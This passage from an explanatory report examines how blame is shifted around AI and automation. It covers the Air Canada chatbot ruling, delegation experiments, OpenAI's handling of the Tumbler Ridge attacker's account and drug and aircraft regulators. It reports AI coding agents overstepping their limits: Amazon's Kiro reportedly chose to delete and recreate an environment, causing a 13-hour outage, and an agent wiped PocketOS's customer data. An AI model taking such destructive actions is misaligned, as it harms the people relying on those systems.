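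The same arithmetic applies to the triage tool. If properly checking a ranking takes three minutes and 30 patients arrive each hour, a nurse would need 90 minutes to check each hour's rankings. The hospital would know before the first shift that she could not check them all.

Elish finds a version of this problem in the certification of aircraft autopilots. Under the American rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the rules count only the pilot as having failed, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Google's self-driving car project decided it could not reasonably solve this takeover problem and stopped relying on a human to take over in the hardest situations.

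### Leaving the decision to an algorithm

People are more willing to delegate a decision when it could hurt someone else. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, Mary Steffel and her collaborators found that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when making it for another person. Algorithms are attractive to delegate to because they can't object to being given the decision.

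When the pandemic stopped school exams in England in 2020, ministers asked the exams regulator to stop grades rising. The regulator set grades with an algorithm that roughly achieved this, lowering almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. After protests, the government dropped the results, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The regulator's chief and the education department's top civil servant lost their jobs within weeks, while the education secretary stayed for another year.

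Laws can also shift blame in advance. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, argues in *Blaming the autonomous vehicle computer as a regulatory strategy* (2022) that the industry has persuaded American states to define the computer as the driver. It makes sense not to fine a robotaxi's passenger for the car's mistakes, but nobody can fine or jail a computer, and the car's legal owner may be a company with no other assets. Victims could still sue the manufacturer, though they would have to prove a defect in complicated software.

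Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot, on the airline's website, told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, for which the airline was responsible, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

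Experiments have produced mixed results on whether delegating to a machine reduces blame. In a laboratory study, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that participants punished people less for a harm when those people had delegated the task to a machine rather than to another person. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) studied blame on public officials in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Americans read about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Following the advice did not protect the judges from blame overall, and the algorithm made no more difference than other sources of advice. Participants who thought a judge had abdicated responsibility by following the algorithm blamed the judge more.

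The studies may disagree because the judges still made the decision, while the laboratory participants had delegated it. That would fit Carro and Lagnado's finding that participants blamed a user less when the user let the AI choose how to make money. If so, an official avoids little blame by treating the algorithm as an adviser and might avoid more by letting it decide, which also makes mistakes hardest to catch.

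Delegation can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from cheating without having to order it.

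### Outages that companies called user error

AI coding agents can change or delete a company's systems on their own, within the permissions people give them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that these agents had caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business. According to The Standard, engineers in one case let an agent called Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a system for 13 hours. The account came from anonymous employees.

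Amazon replied that the incident was one brief interruption to a single service in one of its 39 regions, caused by "user error", not AI. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. The company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

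Both sides agree that someone was using an AI tool and that the permissions were too broad. They disagree about the number and seriousness of the outages, and Amazon's statement does not settle whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both explanations could be true, since loose permissions let the tool do damage, but an engineer with the same permissions might never have deleted a working system. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the product worked as intended.

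The default setting makes the tool ask before acting, which gives people a chance to stop it. The setting also lets the seller blame an engineer who has loosened it. Amazon blamed the engineer, but it also told The Stack that it had added "numerous safeguards". In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon again attributed one incident involving AI tools to user error, but admitted that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

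A customer who blames an AI supplier may get little sympathy. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed several suppliers, including the makers of the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus. Many people online blamed him instead, according to Baba Aissa's (2026) *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

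### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

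Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

The deaths are established, but AI's part in them is not. All three accounts could be true if the software correctly processed an old record that described the school as something else and a person then approved the target. That person's role is the main thing missing from the public accounts. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have been checking targets at once, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on the school. An investigation would need to establish who approved the strike, what they saw, how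 long they had and whether they could have refused. Amodei's answer also suggests that a developer that supplies a model through another company may have no way to find out what the model did, even if everyone acted in good faith.

### Does passing the blame work?

Much of the evidence comes from politics, and it suggests that deflecting blame does not work well. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments in which Americans read about a crisis. Some, chosen at random, read that the elected leader accepted responsibility, some read that the leader blamed others, and the rest read neither. Leaders who accepted responsibility kept more support, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Blaming others either had no effect on support or reduced it. These results held regardless of the severity of the crisis or the participants'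 party.

A mayor who admits fault risks some votes, but a company's admission can become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that accepts blame might help a family suing it win millions of dollars. Companies may therefore keep deflecting blame even when the public would respect them more for accepting it.

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) examines two real failures. In Scotland in 2000, nearly 17,000 school-leavers received missing or incomplete exam results. In England in 2002, an exam board marked some papers to the wrong standard, and 1,945 students later had their overall grades raised. The researchers scored how much blame appeared in six newspapers on each of about 100 days, then tested whether ministers' responses changed the next day's score.

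In Scotland, nothing ministers did had a detectable effect on blame. In England, seven of the education minister's 12 responses did. Blame rose after two early denials and fell after five other responses, four of which included a promise to put things right. The study can't separate the effect of remedies from that of denials, though the pattern seems to favour remedies. There were few responses, and three of the four that promised a remedy also contained a denial. So did a partial offer to re-mark papers, which was followed by more blame.

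England's minister resigned, while no Scottish minister did, although one moved to another post. Delegation should have made the English minister safer, because England had more bodies between the minister and the exams. She resigned less than four weeks after sacking the head of the exams regulator, who publicly attacked her. But two cases can't show that delegation never protects politicians, and an experiment on English councils by James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) suggests that it sometimes does. People blamed politicians less for bad roads if they read that a unit inside the council managed the work than if they read that politicians managed it. Reading that a private firm did the work under contract did not reduce the blame.

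Blame-shifting seems to have worked better in law. HeartWise's licence helped it defeat a negligence claim, and Uber faced no criminal charge. Both outcomes depended on how the company had divided roles before anyone was hurt. Air Canada had no such arrangement and offered its argument after the event. Tesla had always told drivers to stay alert, but a jury still assigned it a third of the fault in the Benavides case. These few cases don't establish a rule, but they give companies some reason to expect more protection from a contract than from a press statement.

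### When dividing responsibility makes people safer

No single party could build a triage tool, run a hospital and treat its patients, and dividing the work lets each party do what it knows best. After the Tempe crash, Uber divided the work in its cars further. One person watched the road, while another recorded what the software did and acted as a second lookout. This was safer than asking one person to both watch the road and record what the software did.

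One test of whether a division of blame is sound or evasive is whether the party that would take the blame can prevent the harm. Only the triage firm can test its tool on patients who take heart drugs, and only the hospital can decide how many nurses work on a busy evening. A contract that made the firm pay for undisclosed faults and the hospital pay for understaffing would give each a reason to fix its own part. The nurse could fairly be blamed for a bad ranking if she had time to check it, knew the tool's weaknesses and could move a patient up the list without asking anyone.

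Some failures will still not be clearly any one party's fault, as when a reasonable cut-off, a common drug and a crowded waiting room combine. One party still has to answer for the whole failure, even if others later share the cost. The Canadian tribunal took this approach with Moffatt, who could recover his money from Air Canada without finding out who had built its chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, the airline was in a much better position to pursue it than a grieving passenger.

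## How did expected blame figure in OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account?

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the mass shooting but decided not to report her to the police. Two weeks after the shooting, it said it would now report such a case. Survivors are suing OpenAI, largely for not telling the police, whereas an earlier British Columbia case held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

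### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, and some urged the company to do so, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (Decoder.ca, 2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. The user opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

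On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the secondary school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Ten days later the internal debate was in the news. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February, and The Logic reported that the government was threatening legislation unless the company made changes. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. She said that under its new rules the company would report the banned account "if it were discovered today". According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), she also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of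 people who repeatedly break the rules on violence.

In April Sam Altman told the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Michigan Public (2026) reported. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 29 April, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

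The province and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other public costs. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court.

### Admissions, allegations and denials

| | OpenAI acknowledges | Plaintiffs allege | OpenAI denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision in June 2025 | It banned the account and did not tell the police | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but leaders overruled them | That its public-relations chief took part, or that politics or public relations played any role |
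| ChatGPT's conduct | She used a second account that it did not detect before the shooting | ChatGPT reinforced her violent thoughts, and an update in autumn 2025 gave her easier access to violent content | That the update had this effect, or that the plaintiffs quote her chats fairly |
| Responsibility | Altman is sorry that the company did not alert the police | OpenAI was negligent, and aided and abetted the shooting | That the law required it to warn the police |

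No court has ruled on any of the allegations, and the plaintiffs' account of the motive changed between April and September. In April they alleged that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because a report "would set a precedent". They said the company would then have to notify the police whenever its safety team found a user planning violence, and would need a dedicated team to do it, according to Legal Newsline. On this account, the leaders feared that if they reported one user, they would be blamed for failing to report others later.

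The September plaintiffs instead allege that public-relations staff overruled the investigators. They say the decision came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or from someone under him, and that Altman approved it. They make this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. Bond quotes nothing about what the investigators recommended or who made the final decision. Even if Kwon is right about Lehane, a manager outside public relations could have overruled the investigators, with or without good reason.

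### Why OpenAI did not call the police

OpenAI says it did not report the account because it did not meet the company's threshold for doing so. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The company also warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade users' privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026).

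Reporting users to the police can do real harm. Officers could visit a teenager who wrote a violent story, and others might stop telling a chatbot about thoughts they need help with. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to protect privacy, because users who expect it to report them may leave. OpenAI would give the same reasons publicly whichever concern mattered more to it.

The immediacy requirement may have decided the case. The attack came eight months after the ban. No public evidence establishes that she was already planning it in June 2025, and even if she was, it was not about to happen. A rule that requires immediate danger excludes slow plans, although police have the most time to stop those.

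### The referral rules before and after

The published threshold has hardly changed. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted the day before the families sued in April, OpenAI says it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the company has changed the evidence it will accept, and reviewers can now report a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases.

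OpenAI says the same conversations did not meet its old test but would meet the new one, so the change must be substantial. Its post mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell what the new threshold is. The lack of published criteria gives reviewers room for judgement and would make it hard to show that the company had broken its own rule.

It is also unclear when the rule changed. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the company has tightened its rules since the ban, which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked for the date but did not get one. If OpenAI changed the rule in 2025, blame for this attack can't have caused the change. The police contact and the better detection of repeat offenders are easier to date, since OpenAI announced them two days after the meeting in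 Ottawa.

In July OpenAI also began telling parents when it closes a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence. In October it said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence.

### What 200 referrals can't show

OpenAI wrote on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post gives no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. We therefore can't tell whether the new rule led to more referrals. Referrals are still rare, at roughly one in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users, based on the user count OpenAI reported in February.

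The number of referrals that proved justified is missing. If the police found a real plan behind 100 of the 200, OpenAI is probably reporting too few people, because others just below its threshold are likely to be dangerous too. If they found two, the threshold may be too low, though 198 false alarms may be acceptable if two attacks were stopped. The police can't always tell which referrals were justified, since a person who does nothing after a visit may have been harmless or may have been deterred. They could at least record whether they found weapons or a plan.

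The figure also leaves out people whom OpenAI reviewed and decided not to report, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The company has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

Very few people who talk about violence go on to commit it, so any rule for reporting them will produce many false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's systems flag 100,000 accounts in a year, and ten of the account holders will attack someone. The next table compares two reporting thresholds, using invented numbers.

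| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of harmless users reported | 0.2% | 5% |
| Harmless users reported | 200 | 5,000 |
| Total reports for each attacker found | 51 | 626 |

Reviewers using the lower threshold are right about 95% of the harmless users, but 625 of every 626 reports they make are false alarms. Compared with reviewers using the strict threshold, they find four more attackers and report 4,800 more harmless people to the police, or 1,200 for each extra attacker. If the police stopped only half of the attackers reported to them, there would be 2,400 extra false alarms for each additional attack prevented. That might be acceptable if a false alarm means that an officer checks a database, but it is much harder to accept if armed officers go to the home of a distressed 17-year-old.

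### The duty to warn

The plaintiffs' main legal argument comes from a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar but then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone who can reasonably be identified, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it.

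Sharma says that no court has applied the rule to an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The unredacted argument became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports.

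OpenAI had also argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. Such arguments are common in disputes over where to hold a trial, but this one also happens to list other parties who might share the blame. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province's attorney general answered that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States.

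Lior thinks the Tarasoff rule could extend to AI companies, and would in one way be easier to justify for them than for therapists. American AI companies have much weaker privacy obligations than therapists, who break a strict duty of confidentiality when they warn the police. But the companies' reviewers are not clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence poorly. Many users who write about violence also don't name a victim. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior therefore proposes a narrow duty that would arise only after a system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case.

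Warning the police doesn't always prevent a killing. Tarasoff died even though her killer's therapist had alerted them. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had already dealt with the attacker and removed firearms from her home, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*. The province alleges that "one telephone call" could have prevented the attack. A call might have persuaded the police to take a known risk more seriously, or it might have done little to change their view of her.

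### Reporting too much, or looking too little

A duty to warn could distort a company's behaviour in two opposite ways, the first of which is excessive reporting. If OpenAI reports a harmless user, most of the burden falls on that user and the police, but if it fails to report an attacker, it may face dozens of lawsuits. A similar imbalance could lead a radiologist to order a biopsy for every scan that an AI tool flags.

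The second is less monitoring. Lior warns that companies may prefer not to learn about threats they would then have to report, much as liability can discourage them from testing their products. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits have based a claim on each of three things OpenAI did for safety.

- OpenAI flagged and reviewed the account, so they say it knew of the danger and should have warned the police.
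- It banned her, so they accuse it of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to have it. She was back on ChatGPT through the second account.
- It told the public that it detects threats and refers them to the police, so they accuse it of taking on that task and doing it carelessly.

All three claims would be harder to make against a company that had never reviewed the account. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make when the company's own staff had reviewed and banned an account. Plaintiffs in other cases also rely on companies' internal flags. A woman suing OpenAI over a stalker says the company had once closed his account for "Mass Casualty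 Weapons" activity, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports. A father whose son killed himself alleges that Google flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it.

Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence. The words "should determine" in the Tarasoff rule would support this, because they could make a company liable for a threat that reasonable monitoring would have found. Lior's own narrower duty would be easier to avoid if it arises only after human review, because a company could limit its liability by employing fewer reviewers. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, but that would reduce the privacy of users who never threatened anyone. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, would go further and require companies to report violent threats.

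OpenAI has so far promised more monitoring. It has also said in its defence that the attacker largely stopped using ChatGPT. The company says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After a series of cautious replies, she wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. This is some evidence that the safeguards frustrated her, and it may help OpenAI in court. But if she took the same questions to another company's chatbot, her leaving made nobody safer and gave OpenAI less chance of noticing a threat. Automatically ending conversations about violence could have the same effect.

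### Was OpenAI protecting itself?

The public facts about June 2025 fit several motives. OpenAI's staff may have applied a strict rule in good faith, its leaders may have wanted to avoid the work of reporting every similar case, or they may have feared a story about ChatGPT and a would-be killer. But fear of blame does not obviously explain the silence. A company that took the threat seriously and cared only about its reputation would have called the police, since an unnecessary report would hurt its reputation far less than the discovery that it had known about a killer. It would have stayed silent to protect its image only if it thought an attack was unlikely or that nobody would find out what it had known.

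The evidence that blame affected OpenAI's behaviour is stronger for the period after the shooting. OpenAI made its promises to Canada 16 days after the shooting and two days after ministers questioned its representatives, while the government was threatening to legislate. The families sued two months later, in April, so political pressure seems to have worked faster than litigation, although the company must have expected lawsuits. Grief over the deaths could also have prompted the promises. Whatever the motive, finding banned users who return and giving the police a contact could prevent harm as well as blame.

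Altman's apology does not contradict OpenAI's position in court, because a company can deserve blame without being liable.

OpenAI has resisted releasing some of the records. British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to hand over the chat logs. OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In the American cases, it tried to keep the attacker's conversations under seal, citing Canadian privacy law, a US law on electronic communications and the police investigation.

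Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected that request on 3 December, apart from narrow redactions. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. Companies facing lawsuits often fight over documents, so this resistance is weak evidence of why OpenAI stayed silent in 2025.

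The conversations will show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read, but not why the company decided as it did. The plaintiffs need the staff's messages from June 2025, the name of whoever made the final decision, and OpenAI's record on similar accounts to establish that. If OpenAI had reported other users on comparable evidence, its threshold would not explain why it treated this account differently. If it had reported none, its explanation would be more believable, and the plaintiffs would have a stronger case that the threshold itself was careless.

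## How do regulators behave when they expect to be blamed?

The Canadian ministers who questioned OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting had their own reputations to protect, since voters could ask why the government had not acted sooner. Regulators' reputations are similarly at risk when something they permitted hurts people. They can also hurt people by acting too slowly, but those victims are much less likely to complain.

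### Two kinds of mistake

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients who need it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay critical of the US drug regulator, compares these mistakes with the two correct decisions. The table adapts its comparison.

| | The drug would save lives | The drug would cost lives |
|---|---|---|
| Agency approves | Patients live, and the company gets most of the credit | Patients die, and their families know which drug did it and who approved it |
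| Agency delays or refuses | Patients die of their illness, and hardly anyone connects this with the agency | Patients are safe, and few people learn of the danger |

Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 500 people a year. If doctors would recognise a harmful drug within a year of its release, delaying approval for another year of trials would lead to 850 more deaths on average (900 minus 50). But approving the drug now carries a 10% risk of a scandal for the official, who could avoid almost all of that risk by asking for more trials.

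Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi quotes the remark in *The Invisible Graveyard* and adds that a three-year delay in approving beta blockers, a type of heart drug, may have led to about 30,000 American deaths. Such estimates usually come from people who want faster approval, and they depend on how quickly doctors would have started prescribing the drug.

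Elected officials showed a similar bias in experiments by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen. They became more willing to hold public managers responsible after seeing performance data, but only if the results were poor (Donaldson 2018, *Politicians happy to blame public servants*). Managers who understand this have more reason to avoid bad results than to seek outstanding ones.

The FDA may be too strict about drugs for some diseases and too lenient about others, rather than too cautious overall. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) discusses work by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who tried to calculate how much caution is right. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They weighed that mistake against the loss of a useful drug and found that trials for pancreatic cancer should allow about 28%, because patients have so little to lose. For some milder diseases,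 even 2.5% was too high. Applying a single convention to very different diseases would explain both the excessive strictness and the excessive leniency, whereas fear of approving bad drugs could explain only the strictness.

### When leniency is safer for the agency

An agency risks less blame for approving something harmful if the harm is hard to see. Asbestos causes diseases that take decades to appear. According to Twight's *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* (1991), the dangers were known by the mid-1930s, but the US government mainly promoted the industry until well into the 1970s. Twight argues that politicians take credit for helping an industry while the public can't see the harm, then try to avoid blame once they can no longer hide it. Asbestos fits this theory, but a single case can't show how widely it applies.

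Delay can also visibly harm the company waiting for approval. The company knows which agency is holding it up and what each month of delay costs, and it can complain to the legislators who control the agency's budget. The people who would be harmed by a bad approval don't yet know it, so before a disaster an agency may hear far more complaints about slowness than about danger.

### Drugs: thalidomide, AIDS and Vioxx

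In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey became a national hero. This was a rare case in which the public could see what a refusal had prevented, because other countries had approved the drug.

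In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. But the number had already been falling, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Because the law had changed, we can't infer from the decline how much reviewers feared another disaster like thalidomide.

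AIDS made the victims of slow drug approval visible, because patients knew they were waiting for treatment and many expected to die before it arrived. In October 1988 more than 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters. The agency had already approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in under four months, and it went on to create faster routes to approval for other drugs against deadly diseases. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Review times roughly halved over the following decade, although the extra staff probably explain much of the drop.

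The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied how deadlines affected the FDA's drug reviews. The FDA pays no fine for missing a deadline, but investors, analysts and patient groups criticise it, he told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008). In his mathematical model, doubling the penalty for lateness could increase the error fourfold or more. Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed the data.

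The painkiller Vioxx revived the FDA's older fear of approving a dangerous drug. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist then told the Senate that the agency could not protect the public from another such drug. The FDA approved 36 new drugs in 2004, 20 in 2005 and 18 in 2007. This fall is consistent with fear of blame, but 2004 was an unusually busy year, and approvals also depend on how many good applications companies submit. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale, which made mistaken approvals easier to correct and gave the agency less need to settle every doubt beforehand.

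In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter explains such shifts by arguing that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with several audiences, including scientists, doctors, companies, patients and Congress. Withdrawing a drug amounts to admitting a mistake, so the agency wants to be sure before it approves one. But it also loses standing if organised patients think it doesn't care about them. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient groups and more media coverage. This is better evidence than the yearly totals, because the same agency reviewed all the drugs he compared. However, rich patient groups may also fund research that makes a drug easier to judge, which could explain some of the difference.

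If Carpenter is right, a damaged reputation could change how the FDA behaves. An agency that expects criticism whatever it does has less to gain from a careful decision. A former employee of the FDA's drug centre wrote in Asterisk that trust in the agency has declined sharply in recent decades.

### Aircraft: the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Congress encouraged this, and a 2018 law directed the agency to make full use of its power to delegate (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA also lacked the staff to do all the certification work itself. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversaw Boeing, had about 40 employees.

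Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, its competitor to a new Airbus. In March 2016, Boeing changed the design of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. In a survey that year of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, almost 40% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

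On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with repeated nose-down commands. A month later, it estimated the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times what it considered acceptable. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying because it decided that the new instructions would reduce the risk enough until July 2019.

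Fifteen crashes over 30 years would average one every two years, and the rate would be lower while the fleet was still small, so the FAA could expect to reach July without another crash. Grounding the MAX, by contrast, would have immediately cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China and the European Union quickly grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

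Industry pressure could explain this leniency, but so could the FAA's ignorance of how MCAS worked. The agency did not receive full details until January 2019, and prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving it about the system. The transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

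The FAA became much stricter after the 737 MAX crashes and kept the plane grounded for 20 months. Congress passed a law that repealed two provisions of a 2018 law directing the agency to streamline certification, and banned manufacturers from interfering with employees who do the FAA's work. Some officials may also have been protecting themselves. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

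In one of its most visible responses to the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in 2019. These certificates confirm that each finished MAX is safe to fly. AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* reports that the agency would issue them itself until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. But the flaw that led to the crashes was in MCAS, which was part of the approved design, so inspecting finished aircraft would not have revealed it. The takeover may have been meant to reassure the public, though the FAA also had reason to check that Boeing had modified the grounded aircraft correctly.

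In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air. Since 2019 the FAA, rather than Boeing, had issued the certificates for new MAXs, but this did not prevent the failure. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) recounts that the agency then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. In October 2024, DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the agency's processes for finding and resolving production problems "not effective".

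The FAA has since loosened its control over Boeing. From September 2025 the two issued certificates in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of them again, after finding similar production quality in both sets of weeks (FAA, 2026). This is better evidence than regulators usually have when they relax a rule. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, so it can't show how they will work when the FAA pays less attention.

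Approvals also took longer. The FAA approved the MAX-7 in August 2026, after "almost a decade" of review (FAA, 2026), and the MAX 10 in October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Broderick's *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* attributes the slower pace of aviation approvals partly to the 2020 law. Both models also had problems with engine de-icing, according to FLYING's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*, and the FAA required a redesign on the MAX-7 because the engine inlet could overheat. Some of the delay therefore made the aircraft safer, but nobody has separated that part from delay caused by the FAA's fear of approving another unsafe aircraft.

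### Nuclear power after Fukushima

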